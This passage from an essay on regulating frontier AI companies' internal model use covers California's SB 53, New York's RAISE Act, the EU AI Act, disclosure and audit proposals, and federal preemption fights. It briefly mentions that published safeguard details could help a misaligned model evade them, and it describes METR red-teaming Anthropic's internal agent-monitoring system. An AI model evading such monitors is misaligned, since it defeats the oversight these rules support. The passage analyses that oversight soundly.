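Under SB 53, developers with revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". An official who reads one company's summary may therefore face the same kind of restriction as that company's engineers.

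Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses in the law. The state receives summaries without the test results behind them, and has no independent way to verify the summaries. The law also doesn't define which changes to a model require an update between reports. At a company that makes 1,000 changes a week, each quarterly summary would cover about 13,000.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar summaries and gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. Developers must also register, so the state at least knows which companies to ask about. According to Kwon and Casper, the act has no whistleblower protections.

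The EU's AI Act appears to cover many systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for those it builds and uses solely for scientific research. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires a detailed report when a model goes on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. For a model that stays inside the company, the main document is a general safety framework, which is much less specific.

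A summary can be accurate without showing a regulator how the work of several compartments combines. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let officials request more than a summary, including a company's code, data and weights. Officials would still need to know which company to investigate, and Kwon and Casper point out that officials could enforce the law only after the company released a system to outsiders.

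### Trade secrets, and who can be told them

Companies have good reasons to resist telling outsiders more, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges several. Disclosing the share of computing power that a company gives to internal models could reveal its research strategy, or show rivals that it has started training a new model, and they might then speed up their own work. A description of how the company uses its models could give away a valuable technique, and a description of its safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them.

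They reply that a company doesn't have to tell everybody the same things. It can publish a general summary, delay sensitive details until they matter less, and give the rest to regulators or to outside evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed "targeted transparency" in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Under this proposal, a company describes a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards to cleared staff and relevant government agencies before using it internally. A technical team would monitor how people used the model, and an oversight board would supervise decisions about its use.

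This reply seems right for most of what a regulator needs, since the purpose of a change usually reveals little about the technique. It is weaker when the overseer needs to know the technique itself. Charnock and colleagues also concede that confidentiality can't remove a company's fear that regulators will dislike what they learn, but that fear doesn't justify withholding the information.

SB 53 similarly lets a developer remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later use that version to find out whether the developer had hidden a hazard along with the trade secret.

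Charnock and colleagues suggest questions for companies to answer about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The most relevant to operators is what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how. The proportion alone could mislead, because the software company that doubled its output with AI could truthfully have reported that people reviewed most of its changes, although they approved most of those without comment. None of the suggested questions covers whether reviewers knew what the changes were for. A company could answer such a question without revealing any purpose, for example by reporting how many changes had a stated purpose that the reviewer could check with the person who requested them.

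### Can an auditor see across compartments?

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An outside auditor can check whether a company did what it said it would do, such as testing a model before release. The auditor would need the same access as a cross-compartment reviewer to find two changes that look harmless separately but do harm together. An auditor who receives a separate report from each compartment is no better placed than the members of Congress who heard that the A-12 aircraft was on schedule when it was not.

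An annual audit can also come too late, since a company may train and replace several models in a year. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who are there all year could ask about a change before training begins, and might notice if nobody could tell them what it was for.

METR's work gives some idea of what such access can achieve. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received existing internal documents and answers to its written and spoken questions.

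In these cases, outsiders learned things in confidence that the public could not, but they had access because the company agreed to it. An embedded evaluator with a pass to one project is in the same position as an engineer on that project. She would be more useful if she could see a list of all the compartments in a model's development and enter any of them. If she were refused entry, she would also need to be able to report it to someone outside the company without losing her contract, since SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation firms from retaliation.

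### Federal attempts to override state law

The state rules may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law in this way.

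The White House has also opposed such laws before they pass. In February 2026 it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would require large developers to publish safety plans and give whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it.

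The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful models to publish information about them, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. In return, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

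Whistleblower protection isn't among those three areas, so that part of SB 53 might survive. But it would be less useful if the state duties whose breach employees can now report were removed. Employees could still report breaches of the federal duties that replaced the state ones, provided the federal duties were at least as demanding.

On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan may go ahead without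 him because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one standard for all 50 states and says inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. Fiefia replies that states act because Congress hasn't, and he objects to an earlier proposal to suspend some state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers above the same computing threshold as SB 53, so the burden on small businesses is a weak argument against letting states keep their own rules for those developers.

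Grassley tried to pass his whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which lawmakers were still trying to amend in November. If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the protections in the next one. For now, two engineers who make the same change for the same company may have different rights to report it, depending on which state's law governs their contracts.
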